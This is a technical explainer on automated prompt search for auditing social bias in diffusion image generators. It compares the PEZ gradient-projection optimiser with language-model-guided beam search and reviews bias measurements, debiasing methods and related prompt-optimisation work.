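# Searching for prompts that expose bias in image generators: PEZ gradient projection compared with language-model beam search

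## Image generators, social bias and the search for revealing prompts

An image generator is a program that turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. Nearly all the generators discussed below are diffusion models, such as the open model Stable Diffusion. If a prompt mentions a person without giving their gender, race or age, the picture will still show some gender, race and age, and the same groups appear repeatedly across many pictures. Researchers call this social bias and have mostly measured it with fixed lists of test prompts such as "a photo of a nurse". A list reveals only the bias its compilers thought to look for, so some researchers have written programs that search for prompts that read as neutral but still produce pictures of almost only men, or almost only white people.

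Two of these programs work very differently. PEZ, which Wen and colleagues published in 2023, follows a gradient through the model and maps the result to real words. Bias-Guided Prompt Search (BGPS) uses a classifier to steer a language model as it writes the prompt. *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (Plitsis, Bouritsas and colleagues, 2026) introduced BGPS and provides the main direct comparison of the two, using an adaptation of PEZ.

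### How a diffusion model makes an image

To train a diffusion model, its developers take a large stock of captioned pictures and bury each one in random noise, a little at a time, typically over 1,000 steps. After $t$ steps the original picture $x_0$ has become

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is Gaussian noise and $\bar\alpha_t$ shrinks from almost 1 to almost 0 as $t$ grows, so that the last step leaves practically nothing of the picture. A neural network receives the noisy version together with the caption and learns to predict the noise.

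To generate a picture, the program works in reverse, starting from pure noise. The network estimates the noise, the program removes part of that estimate, and these two steps repeat, usually a few dozen times, until a clean picture remains. Stable Diffusion does this on a compressed version of the picture, which a decoder expands into pixels at the end. Because every run starts from different noise, the same prompt gives a different picture each time. Bias is a property of the distribution of pictures that a prompt can produce, so a single picture of a male surgeon can't establish whether the generator is biased.

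The prompt enters through a text encoder, a separate network that converts the words into vectors. The denoising network receives these vectors at every step, so the text shapes the picture from the first rough outline to the last detail. Most systems also exaggerate its influence. At each step the network makes two predictions, one with the prompt and one with an empty prompt, and the program combines them:

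$$\tilde\epsilon = (1+w)\,\epsilon(x_t,\text{prompt}) - w\,\epsilon(x_t,\text{empty})$$

The number $w$ sets the guidance strength. At zero, the empty prompt drops out of the formula. Higher values make the pictures match the text more closely but vary somewhat less. Plitsis and colleagues generate their Stable Diffusion 1.5 pictures with 50 denoising steps and a guidance scale of 7.5, which are common settings for that model.

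### Tokens, embeddings and two kinds of prompt

A tokenizer first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Stable Diffusion 1.5's vocabulary has about 49,000 tokens. Each token has an embedding, a vector of 768 numbers that represents it inside the model. The text encoder looks up these embeddings and combines them, so that the vector for each position also reflects the surrounding words.

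A word's embedding can carry associations beyond its dictionary meaning. *How Bias Binds* (Li, Chang and Chen, 2026) compared the vectors of ordinary words with average vectors for pictures of men and of women. In the prompt "an assistant wearing a pink hat", the vector for "pink" correlated strongly with the female average, whereas "orange" lay closer to the male one, though neither word mentions gender. A bias search looks for words like these, which seem neutral to a reader but still skew the picture.

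A prompt made of real tokens is called a hard prompt, and anyone can type it. A program with access to the model can instead feed the encoder vectors that need not match any token, which is called a soft prompt. Soft prompts can have strong effects. In *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, Shen, Du and colleagues (2023) placed five such vectors in front of occupation prompts, tuned them for balance, and cut the average gender imbalance of Stable Diffusion 1.5 by almost two thirds. But nobody can read these vectors or enter them in a text box, so soft prompts are of little use to an auditor who wants to know what ordinary users will encounter.

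### How researchers measure the bias

The usual procedure is simple. Researchers write a prompt that leaves the attribute open, generate many pictures from it, and run each picture through an attribute classifier, a second model that predicts the apparent gender, race or age of the person shown. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, define the female ratio of a prompt $p$ as

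$$R_f(p) = \frac{|F(p)|}{|F(p)| + |M(p)|}$$

where $F(p)$ and $M(p)$ are the sets of pictures that the classifier labels female and male. When a search aims at a particular group, the fraction of pictures in that group is the target share. A target share of 0.8 for men means that eight pictures in ten came out male. An even split is 0.5 for gender, and 0.25 for race in the tests of Plitsis and colleagues, whose classifiers distinguish four racial groups. The classifier judges appearance only. *Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) makes the point that a synthetic picture can show gender presentation but has no gender identity behind it. Classifier mistakes and small numbers of pictures both add error to the share.

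Luccioni and colleagues audited 150 occupations in Stable Diffusion and other generators in 2023, and Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, sum up the result as "pervasive male and white dominance". Their own audit, published in September 2026, covers 8,000 pictures from four versions of Stable Diffusion. Even though they chose ten historically male and ten historically female occupations, 76.4% of the pictures came out male, including 57.6% of those for the historically female occupations. The male share was 77.0% in Stable Diffusion 1.5, 81.0% in the later SDXL and 70.1% in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, so it did not fall steadily across versions.

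Girrbach and colleagues wrote 3,217 gender-neutral prompts about activities, places and objects as well as occupations, ran them through five open generators, and kept about 2.3 million usable pictures. Men predominated in almost every kind of scene except stereotypically feminine ones. Prompts about baby care produced about 88% women, compared with about 3% for prompts about mowing. The share of women was about 96% for nursing jobs and about 1% for construction jobs.

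Commercial image generators still produce stereotyped pictures. In *IMPLICIT-Bench*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave generators neutral prompts and scored how strongly each picture showed a recorded stereotype, on a scale from 0 to 5. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 averaged 3.49 and Google's Nano Banana 2 averaged 3.16. The test used only the 1,831 scenes, out of 4,705, that had already produced the stereotype in a different generator, Qwen-Image, so these averages don't represent everyday use. They do show that scenes triggering a stereotype in one company's model tend to trigger it in the others.

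### What a fixed list of prompts misses

Averaging the male share over many occupations can hide gender bias, because male-leaning and female-leaning occupations cancel out. Shen and colleagues tested their work on 50 occupations, all in the form "a photo of the face of a {occupation}, a person". When Plitsis and colleagues ran these prompts on the unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.5, the male share was 0.53, which is close to even. Using the same model, Shen and colleagues had taken the absolute difference between the male and female fractions for each prompt, then averaged those differences. The result was 0.67, equivalent to a split of roughly 83 to 17 on a typical prompt. The two figures are consistent. If every prompt split 83 to 17, and slightly more than half of them leaned male, the overall male share would be about 0.53.

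The choice of jobs also affects the measured bias. Stable Diffusion 1.5 depicts men 53% of the time on one list of jobs and 77% of the time on Gupta and Brown's list. Gupta and Brown also used other wordings and another classifier, so the list may not explain the whole difference, but no single number can describe the model's bias. Most lists also contain little except jobs. Girrbach and colleagues found that occupation prompts tend to produce extreme gender ratios, with most giving almost only men, while prompts about a person and an object cluster around 40% women. Work that looks only at occupations has therefore studied what they call "a particularly extreme example".

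Words added to a job title can also affect bias. *Beyond the Prompt* (2025), which compares six open generators, reports that adding "corporate" to a portrait prompt shifts the pictures towards men and "beautiful" shifts them towards women. Li and colleagues tested how such additions affect debiasing methods, which alter a generator to produce more balanced groups. They measured bias with a score where zero means perfect balance. For plain prompts about a CEO, the original Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 0.91, and one debiasing method reduced this to 0.04. When the prompts also mentioned clothing or objects, the same method scored 0.61. A second method's score for mechanics rose from 0.09 to 0.42.

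This barely changes the averages over all 36 occupations, largely because both methods had already done badly on many of them. The first method's average moved from 0.68 to 0.73 and the second's from 0.62 to 0.61. The damage is visible in individual cases that had looked like successes on the plain test, which are the cases where an auditor is most likely to stop looking.

### Two debiased versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5

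A prompt search could be most useful for debiased models, since their developers have already dealt with the obvious prompts. Plitsis and colleagues ran their comparison on the original Stable Diffusion 1.5 and two debiased versions of it.

Shen and colleagues made the first by fine-tuning, or further training. In each round, the model generates a batch of pictures from one occupation prompt, and a classifier estimates the gender and race of each face. The training program then works out how to make the batch match an even distribution with the least change. If eight faces in ten look male, the program picks roughly the three that the classifier rates least clearly male, labels them "female", and adjusts the model so that its pictures move towards the assigned labels. A second term in the training objective penalises any other change in the picture. The training adjusts a small set of weights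 added to the text encoder and leaves the denoising network unchanged.

On the 50 test occupations, the version trained for gender and race together reduced the average gender gap from 0.67 to 0.16. The gap is measured for each prompt before averaging, so opposite biases in different prompts cancelling out cannot explain the reduction. However, the test prompts used the same template as the training prompts, with only the occupations changed. Shen and colleagues also tested 40 occupation-related captions from a public dataset, such as "A philosopher reading. Oil painting." The gender gap on these was 0.32, much smaller than with other methods but twice as large as on the training template.

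The second version uses DiffLens, which Shi, Li and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability*. DiffLens intervenes during image generation and leaves the model's weights unchanged. It reads the activations, the internal numbers that the denoising network computes, at the network's narrowest layer. A sparse autoencoder, a small auxiliary network, represents these activations with a handful of active features out of 5,120. A gradient-based score then identifies the features that most influence apparent gender, age or race. During generation, the program picks a group at random, multiplies that group's features by a constant (1.4 to 1.5 for gender), and passes the difference back into the denoising network.

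Shi and colleagues measure the distance between the resulting mix of groups and an even mix. For gender, this distance fell from 0.564 to 0.046. For race it fell less, from 0.558 to 0.401. These figures are averages over only four occupations. The autoencoder was trained on 100,000 pictures made with prompts of the form "A face photo of a" followed by a demographic group and a job.

On the 50 curated prompts, Plitsis and colleagues found a male share of 0.49 for the fine-tuned version and 0.31 for the DiffLens version, which had evidently overshot an even split. The prompts behind both methods mostly describe face photographs of people with named jobs, so much ordinary language remains untried.

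### The search problem

Write a prompt as a sequence of tokens $s = (s_1, \dots, s_N)$ and let $a$ be the target group, for instance men. The search is for

$$\max_{s}\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{noise}}\big[\,P(A = a \mid s, \text{noise})\,\big]$$

where $A$ is the group that the classifier assigns to the picture. The expectation runs over all the random noise that could go into the generator, so the quantity in the formula is the target share that a prompt would reach over an unlimited number of pictures.

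The prompt "A photo of a man" would score close to 1 on this formula, but an auditor would learn nothing from it. The prompt must therefore also be neutral, meaning that it does not state the attribute or plainly imply it, for example with a pronoun or a gendered name. It must be natural as well, because a jumble of word fragments that happens to yield only men is poor evidence about what users will see. Both conditions are much harder to put into a formula than the target share, and a method that optimises the share without them will tend to produce prompts that break them.

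Even without the conditions, the problem is hard. Eight positions and a vocabulary of 49,000 tokens allow 49,000⁸ sequences, or about 3 × 10³⁷. A computer that checked a billion sequences per second would need about 10²¹ years to check them all. Real checks are far slower, because each candidate requires ten pictures at 50 denoising steps each, or 500 steps in total.

A program also cannot search through prompts in small steps, which is how machine learning normally handles enormous search spaces. A gradient gives the direction in which to change a number slightly, but no token lies one per cent of the way from "nurse" to "doctor". Embeddings can change slightly, but a program that adjusts them without constraint ends up with a soft prompt that nobody can type.

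PEZ and BGPS get around this in opposite ways. PEZ works with free vectors and repeatedly replaces them with the nearest real tokens to evaluate the resulting prompt. BGPS uses only real tokens throughout and limits the candidates to continuations that a language model rates as likely. Both come from prompt inversion, the task of finding a prompt that reproduces a given picture, and both become bias searches when the goal is a classifier's output instead of resemblance to that picture.

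Comparing PEZ with beam search means asking how far each method can push the target share beyond what ordinary prompts give, whether its prompts stay neutral or raise the share by including a word like "he" or "Maria", and whether anyone would ever type them. An auditor may not need a search at all, since a language model will write neutral-sounding, stereotyped prompts on request, at almost no cost and without access to the image generator's internals.

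## How PEZ finds prompts by following a gradient

PEZ starts from random tokens and needs only a model, its vocabulary and a number to minimise. Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023) designed it in *Hard Prompts Made Easy* so that an optimiser could find hard prompts automatically, as one already could for soft prompts. People mostly find good hard prompts by trial and error. An optimiser reliably finds good soft prompts, but they are unreadable and don't work on a model whose embeddings have a different size.

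PEZ doesn't need a list of promising phrases or a language model to suggest wording. It can optimize any objective that has a gradient with respect to the prompt. Wen and colleagues used it to match a picture, capture the style that several pictures share, shorten a long prompt, and classify film reviews and news articles. Plitsis and colleagues adapted it to search for bias by scoring each prompt with an attribute classifier after a single denoising step.

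Wen and colleagues also argue that an optimiser can find words that nobody would think to try. In one of their prompts, a single emoji produced both the trees in the picture and its colour scheme. In a news-sorting test with only two training examples per topic, some of the prompts PEZ found mentioned the BBC, and another contained the phrase "Brian blog", as if the articles were blog posts. Useful words like these are usually mixed with fragments that are not words.

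### Earlier methods that swap tokens

Gradient search over text began with attacks on classifiers. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, looked for the single character whose replacement would do most damage to a classifier's answer. Trying every replacement would take one run of the classifier for each. HotFlip estimates all of them from one forward run and one backward run, which computes the gradient of the loss $J$. Let $x_i$ be a vector with a 1 for the character at position $i$ and a 0 for every other character in the alphabet. The estimated effect of changing character $a$ to character $b$ is

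$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(a)}}$$

and the program makes the change with the largest value. In one example, turning "mood" into "mooP" moved a story about Soweto from "World", at 57% confidence, to "Sci/Tech", at 95%. Whole words were harder. When Ebrahimi and colleagues required each new word to be close in meaning to the old one and to be the same part of speech, they could fool the classifier on only 41 sentences, 2% of those it had classified correctly.

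*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) used the same estimate to write prompts. For each position in the prompt, it ranks the vocabulary by the dot product of each token's embedding with the gradient and keeps the best $k$ tokens. It then runs the model on each of these and keeps the one that performs best. The extra runs are needed because a gradient estimates the effect of very small changes, and swapping a token is a large one. The best prompt for judging film reviews with the language model RoBERTa added "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally" after each review. It reached 91.4% accuracy, compared with 85.2% for a prompt the researchers wrote by hand.

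AutoPrompt's weakness is that every update needs $k$ additional runs of the model for each position it searches. This is tolerable for a text classifier but much less so for an image generator.

### Projecting once, or after every step

A program can adjust the embeddings directly instead of testing candidates one by one. It must then convert the resulting vectors back to real tokens by projection, which replaces each vector with the nearest token embedding in the vocabulary.

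Projecting a soft prompt only once, after optimising it, fails because the token nearest to a free vector is a poor guide to what that vector does to the model. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Prompt Waywardness* by training soft prompts to solve a classification task while staying close to the embeddings of an unrelated text chosen beforehand. They used 62 such texts, including instructions for different tasks and random sentences from a large collection. On film reviews, these prompts averaged 91.9% accuracy, compared with 92.4% for soft prompts trained only to solve the task, yet projecting them gave back the unrelated text almost word for word.

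Khashabi and colleagues searched for these prompts deliberately, so their result shows that misleading soft prompts exist near any text, but not how often an ordinary search finds one. The result was also harder to get with prompts of only four tokens. But image generators have the same problem. In *Wayward Concepts in Multimodal Models*, Trabucco, Gurinas and colleagues (2025) trained 4,800 embeddings for 40 visual concepts, using Stable Diffusion 2.1 and two other models. One embedding whose nearest word was "cat" made Stable Diffusion draw a vase. They found working embeddings for the same concept scattered across the embedding space, close to unrelated words.

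The other plan is to project after every step, so that the search never strays from real tokens. If $P_t$ is the prompt after $t$ steps, $\mathcal{L}$ the loss and $\eta$ the step size, the update is

$$P_{t+1} = \mathrm{Proj}_E\big[\,P_t - \eta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(P_t)\,\big]$$

where $\mathrm{Proj}_E$ stands for projection onto the table of token embeddings $E$. Shi, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Human Readable Prompt Tuning*, used this update as a baseline under the name AutoPrompt-SGD. Their own method, FluentPrompt, adds random noise inside the brackets, which shrinks as the search goes on, and a penalty for unnatural text. They added the noise mainly to get a variety of prompts.

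Projecting at every step can instead leave the search stuck. Unless a step moves the vector closer to another token than to its current one, the projection returns it to where it started. The next gradient is then the same, so the search repeats the same failed step.

### The PEZ algorithm

PEZ keeps a soft prompt throughout the search but feeds the model only real tokens. For a prompt of $M$ tokens, it works as follows.

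1. Draw $M$ tokens at random and copy their embeddings into a soft prompt $P = [e_1, \dots, e_M]$.
2. Project a copy of the soft prompt, one position at a time:
$$P' = \mathrm{Proj}_E(P), \qquad \mathrm{Proj}_E(e_i) = \arg\min_{v \in E} \lVert v - e_i \rVert_2$$
3. Run the model on the projected prompt and take the gradient there:
$$g = \nabla_{P'}\,\mathcal{L}(P')$$
4. Apply that gradient to the soft prompt, with step size $\gamma$:
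$$P \leftarrow P - \gamma g$$
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, then project $P$ once more and return the tokens.

The unusual part is that the gradient comes from $P'$ but moves $P$. Taking it at $P'$ prevents the failure that Khashabi and colleagues describe, because the search cannot benefit from a spot between tokens that the model never receives. Applying it to $P$ prevents the search from getting stuck so easily. PEZ never resets the soft prompt to a token, so after $T$ steps it holds the running total of everything the gradients have contributed:

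$$P_T = P_0 - \gamma \sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t$$

Many small updates in one direction eventually change the token. Unlike AutoPrompt, PEZ doesn't test candidates, so it may well switch to a worse token. The next gradient is then computed at that token and can move the soft prompt away from it again. Each step takes one forward and one backward pass, however large the vocabulary is.

### A worked example

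Suppose the prompt is a single token and each embedding is a single number. The vocabulary has three tokens, with embeddings 0, 1 and 3. The loss is $(x-3)^2$, so the token at 3 is best, and the gradient is $2(x-3)$. The step size is 0.05 and the search starts at 0.

At 0 the gradient is −6, so the first step moves the value up to 0.3. A method that projects after every step then moves it back to the nearest token, which is 0, and every later step repeats this.

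PEZ takes the same first step but keeps the soft value of 0.3. The nearest token is still 0, so the gradient is again −6 and the soft value rises to 0.6. The nearest token is now 1, where the gradient is −4, so each step adds 0.2. The ninth step brings the soft value to 2.0, exactly halfway between the tokens at 1 and 3. If the tie goes to 1, the next step takes it to 2.2. The nearest token is then 3, where the gradient is zero, and the search stops. The soft value never reaches 3, but the final projection still returns the right token.

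The method that projects every time would also work with a large enough step size. With a step size of 0.1, it gets from 0 to 1 and stays there, but with 0.3 it reaches 3 in two steps. In their language-model tests, Wen and colleagues used learning rates of 0.1 to 0.5 for PEZ and 1 to 10 for the methods that project at every step. So those methods can work, but they depend more than PEZ does on a good choice of step size.

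PEZ can also fail to settle on the best token. If the loss is $(x-1.8)^2$, the token at 1 is the best available. But the gradient at 1 pushes the soft value up, and the gradient at 3 pushes it back down. The soft value hovers around 2 while the prompt flips between the two tokens, spending about two steps in five on the worse one. Returning the last token may therefore return the worse one. In practice, users keep the best prompt seen during the run. Williams, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) do this over 3,000 steps in *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models*, and Plitsis and colleagues do the same in their bias search.

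### The link to networks with binary weights

Wen and colleagues took the idea from research on neural networks whose weights are limited to a few values so that the networks run faster and need less memory. Training such a network is difficult in the same way as searching for a prompt, because each gradient step is tiny compared with the gaps between allowed values.

*BinaryConnect* (Courbariaux, Bengio and David, 2015) trained networks whose weights are all +1 or −1. The method stores a decimal number for each weight, rounds it to +1 or −1 for the forward and backward passes, and then adds the resulting update to the stored decimal. In effect, the final weight is the sign of a long sum of small updates. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, a network with binary weights had an error rate of 9.90%, compared with 10.64% for the same network with ordinary weights. The method and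 its variants had become the standard way to train such networks by the time *Demystifying and Generalizing BinaryConnect* (Dockhorn, Yu and colleagues, 2021) analysed it mathematically.

The published PEZ algorithm is BinaryConnect with token embeddings in place of +1 and −1, except that it does not limit how far the soft prompt can drift from the vocabulary. BinaryConnect clips the stored decimals to the range from −1 to 1 because they could otherwise grow very large with no effect on the rounded weights.

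*Training Quantized Nets* (Li, De and colleagues, 2017) offers some theory on why keeping the decimals helps. It compares BinaryConnect with two methods that store only rounded weights. Deterministic rounding goes to the nearest allowed value and can leave weights stuck at their starting point, as in the example above. Stochastic rounding goes up or down at random, with probabilities that make the result correct on average. Wen and colleagues call projecting after every step "stochastic rounding", but nearest-token projection isn't random, so it corresponds to deterministic rounding.

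Stochastic rounding keeps moving but doesn't settle. Training normally ends with smaller and smaller steps so that the search can close in on a good solution. With stochastic rounding, smaller steps make every move rarer but don't change the relative odds of different moves, so the search makes the same choices more slowly. In a one-dimensional test with a million iterations, BinaryConnect concentrated on the best value as the step size shrank, while stochastic rounding stayed spread out.

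None of this guarantees that PEZ will find a good prompt. The convergence proofs assume that the loss is convex, which roughly means it has a single valley, and that the allowed values are evenly spaced. PEZ meets neither assumption, because the loss over prompts has many valleys and a vocabulary is tens of thousands of irregularly spaced points in hundreds of dimensions. For BinaryConnect, the proofs also describe only the stored decimal weights, not the rounded ones.

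### Results on prompt inversion

Wen and colleagues first tested PEZ on prompt inversion, using CLIP, a pair of networks that turn pictures and texts into vectors. CLIP's training gives a picture and its caption similar vectors. For a target picture $x$, with text encoder $f$, image encoder $g$ and cosine similarity $S$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(P, x) = 1 - S\big(f(P),\, g(x)\big)$$

The search takes little compute because it never runs the image generator. "Hard Prompts Made Easy" ran it for 3,000 steps with eight-token prompts, then gave each prompt to Stable Diffusion 2, which uses the same text encoder as the search. The paper then compared the generated images with the target image using a larger CLIP model that was not used in the search.

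The scores below are average similarities for 100 pictures from each of four collections: LAION (pictures from the web), MS COCO (everyday photographs), Celeb-A (celebrity portraits) and Lexica.art (AI-generated art). CLIP Interrogator is a popular tool that captions a picture with a separate model and then adds keywords from a bank of about 106,000 artist names and stock phrases.

| Method | Tokens | LAION | MS COCO | Celeb-A | Lexica.art |
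|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 8 | 0.697 | 0.674 | 0.602 | 0.711 |
| AutoPrompt-SGD | 8 | 0.689 | 0.669 | 0.595 | 0.702 |
| FluentPrompt | 8 | 0.688 | 0.671 | 0.583 | 0.702 |
| CLIP Interrogator | about 77 | 0.707 | 0.690 | 0.558 | 0.762 |
| CLIP Interrogator | 8 | 0.539 | 0.575 | 0.360 | 0.532 |
| Soft prompt | 8 | 0.408 | 0.420 | 0.451 | 0.554 |
| PEZ with keyword bank | 8 | 0.702 | 0.689 | 0.629 | 0.740 |

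With about a tenth of the tokens, PEZ came close to CLIP Interrogator on two collections. It did better on portraits, where CLIP Interrogator's keyword bank has few useful words, and clearly worse on AI art, where the bank contains most of the phrases from the original prompts. When both were limited to eight tokens, PEZ did far better, but that comparison favors PEZ because CLIP Interrogator's caption alone can use up all eight. Soft prompts did worst on web pictures and everyday photographs, and beat only the eight-token CLIP Interrogator on portraits and AI art. They had fitted CLIP's loss in a way that didn't carry over to the generated pictures, even though CLIP and the image generator shared a text encoder.

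The lead over the methods that project at every step is much smaller, between 0.003 and 0.019, and these scores have no error bars. So the trap in the worked example is real, but with a well-chosen step size it lowered the older methods' scores very little on this task.

Prompts of about 16 tokens gave the best pictures. Adding more tokens kept lowering the CLIP loss but didn't improve the pictures, because long prompts started to fit quirks of CLIP that the generator didn't share. A bias search runs the same risk whenever it optimises an easily computed substitute for the pictures.

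### A penalty for unnatural text

Nothing in the basic loss favours readable prompts. For their tests on language models, Wen and colleagues borrowed a fluency term from FluentPrompt:

$$\mathcal{L}(P) = (1-\mu)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(P) + \mu\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{fluency}}(P)$$

The fluency loss is the negative log-probability that a language model assigns to the prompt, token by token, so unlikely sequences have a higher loss. The weight $\mu$ was 0.003 in most tests.

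Shi, Han and colleagues had found that this small weight improved both readability and accuracy. On film reviews, accuracy rose from 87.6% to 88.9%. Perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model, fell from roughly 900,000 to 19,000 for a typical prompt, though text at that level is still gibberish. Some prompts had much lower perplexity, such as *Kubrick, "The Shining*, which scored 13 and had an accuracy of 87.5%.

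Wen and colleagues report that the fluency term helps prompts transfer between models. They optimised prompts for film reviews on GPT-2 Large, picked the best five for each method, and tested them on four larger models. The table gives accuracy in per cent with standard errors. "Template only" means the question with no added prompt.

| Model | Template only | AutoPrompt-SGD | PEZ | PEZ with fluency |
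|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large (source) | 80.8 | 87.6 ± 0.4 | 88.1 ± 0.2 | 88.1 ± 0.6 |
| GPT-2 XL | 73.9 | 78.2 ± 2.7 | 77.8 ± 3.5 | 79.7 ± 3.3 |
| T5-LM-XL | 52.8 | 56.0 ± 1.7 | 61.1 ± 2.9 | 63.3 ± 2.3 |
| OPT 2.7B | 72.5 | 73.7 ± 1.6 | 76.9 ± 1.3 | 77.2 ± 3.8 |
| OPT 6.7B | 58.7 | 65.3 ± 1.8 | 71.7 ± 3.2 | 72.4 ± 1.8 |

The version with fluency scores higher on all four larger models, but by 0.3 to 2.2 points, less than either version's standard error in every row. With five prompts per method, these results can't establish that fluency helps transfer. PEZ's advantage of about seven points over AutoPrompt-SGD on the largest model is more convincing.

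The fluency term also did little to make the prompts read like natural English. With the term on, one prompt PEZ found was "negative vibeThis immatureollywood MandarinollywoodThis energetic screenplay." Wen and colleagues say that no method in this test produced coherent sentences. Giving the term a larger weight would presumably make the text more natural but somewhat worsen results on the main objective.

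A further obstacle for image generators is that the fluency loss needs a model that predicts the next token, and CLIP's text encoder doesn't do that, as Williams and colleagues note. A second model could supply the probabilities, but it would usually split text into different tokens, so the method would need a way to translate between the two vocabularies. Wen and colleagues used no fluency term in their image experiments.

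### Restricting the vocabulary

The keyword-bank version of PEZ changes only the projection. The soft prompt can still move anywhere, but the program replaces its vectors only with tokens from an approved bank, so every prompt it tries is made of approved tokens. When Wen and colleagues used CLIP Interrogator's bank, scores rose on all four collections, most on AI art and portraits. A smaller vocabulary evidently need not weaken the search, at least when the bank suits the task.

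An auditor could use the same technique to keep "he", "woman" and gendered first names out of a bias search. This would be only a partial safeguard, because CLIP's vocabulary includes pieces of words, and two harmless pieces side by side can spell a gendered word. The list would also have to cover every name and noun that implies a gender, and compiling it would require some of the human judgement that gradient search was meant to avoid.

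### Later optimisers

Later work has mostly tried to fix one of two faults, the crudeness of projection or the habit of changing one token at a time. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *STEPS*, address both by estimating a probability for whole prompts. At each iteration, the gradient proposes a short list of tokens for every position. With 32 candidates in each of five positions there are already 33.5 million possible prompts, too many to score. STEPS therefore represents the probability of a prompt as a product of small matrices, one for each token:

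$$p(x_1, \dots, x_d) = G_1(x_1)\,G_2(x_2)\cdots G_d(x_d)$$

With the matrix sizes used in the paper, about 40,000 numbers describe all 33.5 million probabilities. The program draws 100 complete prompts from this distribution, one token after another, and computes their losses. Since it samples several tokens together, it can find words that help only in combination.

Qiu and colleagues report that STEPS consistently beats earlier methods at matching pictures and at producing prompts that also work on other generators, but it is slower than PEZ. For a five-token prompt on one graphics card, STEPS needed about 7 minutes and PEZ about 1.6. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a descendant of AutoPrompt that tests large batches of single-token swaps, took 13 to 14 minutes. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) still tries PEZ as an alternative to GCG.

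Computing a gradient through all of a generator's denoising steps takes a lot of memory and time. Wen and colleagues avoided this by optimising against CLIP. *On Discrete Prompt Optimization for Diffusion Models* instead replaces the full gradient with a "Shortcut Text Gradient", whose memory use and running time stay constant. The method also limits the search to words related to the user's prompt, much as a word bank does.

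Several newer methods add the knowledge of language that PEZ lacks. *EDITOR* (2025) starts from an automatic caption instead of random tokens, optimises its embedding, and projects only once. It avoids the usual collapse by using a model trained to turn embeddings into text, instead of looking up the nearest token as older methods did. *Interpretable Prompts made Edit-Friendly* (2026) uses a language model that generates text by diffusion for the inversion. *BayesPO* (Zhou and Ou, 2026), which writes prompts for language models, still uses the gradient, but to guide random sampling of tokens. It favours prompts that do well on the task and to which a language model assigns high probability.

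## How guided beam search lets a language model write the prompts

In guided beam search, a language model proposes every word, so the search covers only text to which the model assigns a reasonably high probability. A second model then helps pick the continuations that shift the pictures towards the target group. PEZ has no built-in mechanism that favours prompts someone might type, and adding a fluency penalty did little to produce them.

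Plitsis and colleagues argue that auditors have so far had to choose between coverage and readability. Prompt lists are realistic but narrow. Gradient search covers more but returns strings such as "nurse kerala matplotlib tbody", and nobody can tell which parts of such a string affect the pictures. *Discovering Failure Modes of Text-guided Diffusion Models via Adversarial Search* had already looked for natural-looking prompts that make a generator go wrong, but mainly ones that produce the wrong content.

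The probability a language model assigns to a prompt is only a proxy for how likely users are to type it. Many prompts for AI art are lists of keywords and artist names, like the phrases in CLIP Interrogator's bank, and a language model told to write one sentence will rarely produce such lists. Restricting the search to likely text therefore excludes some prompts that people use, along with gibberish.

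### Visually Guided Decoding

The method comes from prompt inversion. Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Visually Guided Decoding*, wanted prompts that a user can read and edit. They took their formula from the noisy channel model, a long-established method in machine translation. To translate a French sentence, a noisy-channel program looks for English text that accounts well for the French and is also likely as English. For a picture $I$ and a prompt $T$, the equivalent is

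$$\hat T = \arg\max_T\; P(I \mid T)\,P(T)^{\alpha}$$

Here $P(I \mid T)$ is the probability that the generator produces the picture from the prompt, and $P(T)$ is the probability that a language model assigns to the prompt. The exponent $\alpha$ controls how much weight the language model has, and Kim and colleagues use 0.67.

Computing $P(I \mid T)$ directly would mean running the diffusion model for every candidate text, which the guided beam search paper rules out as intractable. The search uses a CLIP similarity score instead. This works best with the CLIP model whose text encoder the generator uses. For Stable Diffusion 2.1, guiding the search with either of two other CLIP models lowered the similarity to the target picture from 0.735 to 0.655 or 0.626.

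A language model writes from left to right, so the probability of a text is a product of next-token probabilities:

$$P(T) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

A program that always picks the most likely next token fixes the start of a text without checking what could follow. Beam search reduces this problem by extending several partial texts, called beams, in parallel. Visually Guided Decoding uses beam search as follows.

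1. Find the token in CLIP's vocabulary that best matches the picture, and give it to the language model as a starting point.
2. Extend each of the ten beams with its ten likeliest next tokens, which gives 100 candidates.
3. Score every candidate with the formula above and keep the best ten.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until longer texts no longer score better or the prompt reaches its maximum length.

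The language model supplies the candidates, and CLIP helps choose among them. The two models exchange ordinary text, so guided beam search avoids the vocabulary mismatch that makes it awkward to add a fluency term to PEZ.

The search is also fast because it needs no gradients and never runs the image generator. Kim and colleagues measured about 15 seconds per prompt on one graphics card, compared with 193 seconds for PEZ.

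### Whether inversion rewards unlikely text

Kim and colleagues argue that inversion without a language model actively favours strange wording. Bayes' theorem gives

$$P(I \mid T) = \frac{P(I)\,P(T \mid I)}{P(T)}$$

and $P(I)$ does not depend on the prompt. Maximising the left-hand side therefore means maximising $P(T \mid I)/P(T)$. Since $P(T)$ stands in the denominator, they conclude that the search minimises the probability of the text, and that this is why earlier methods produced such awkward prompts.

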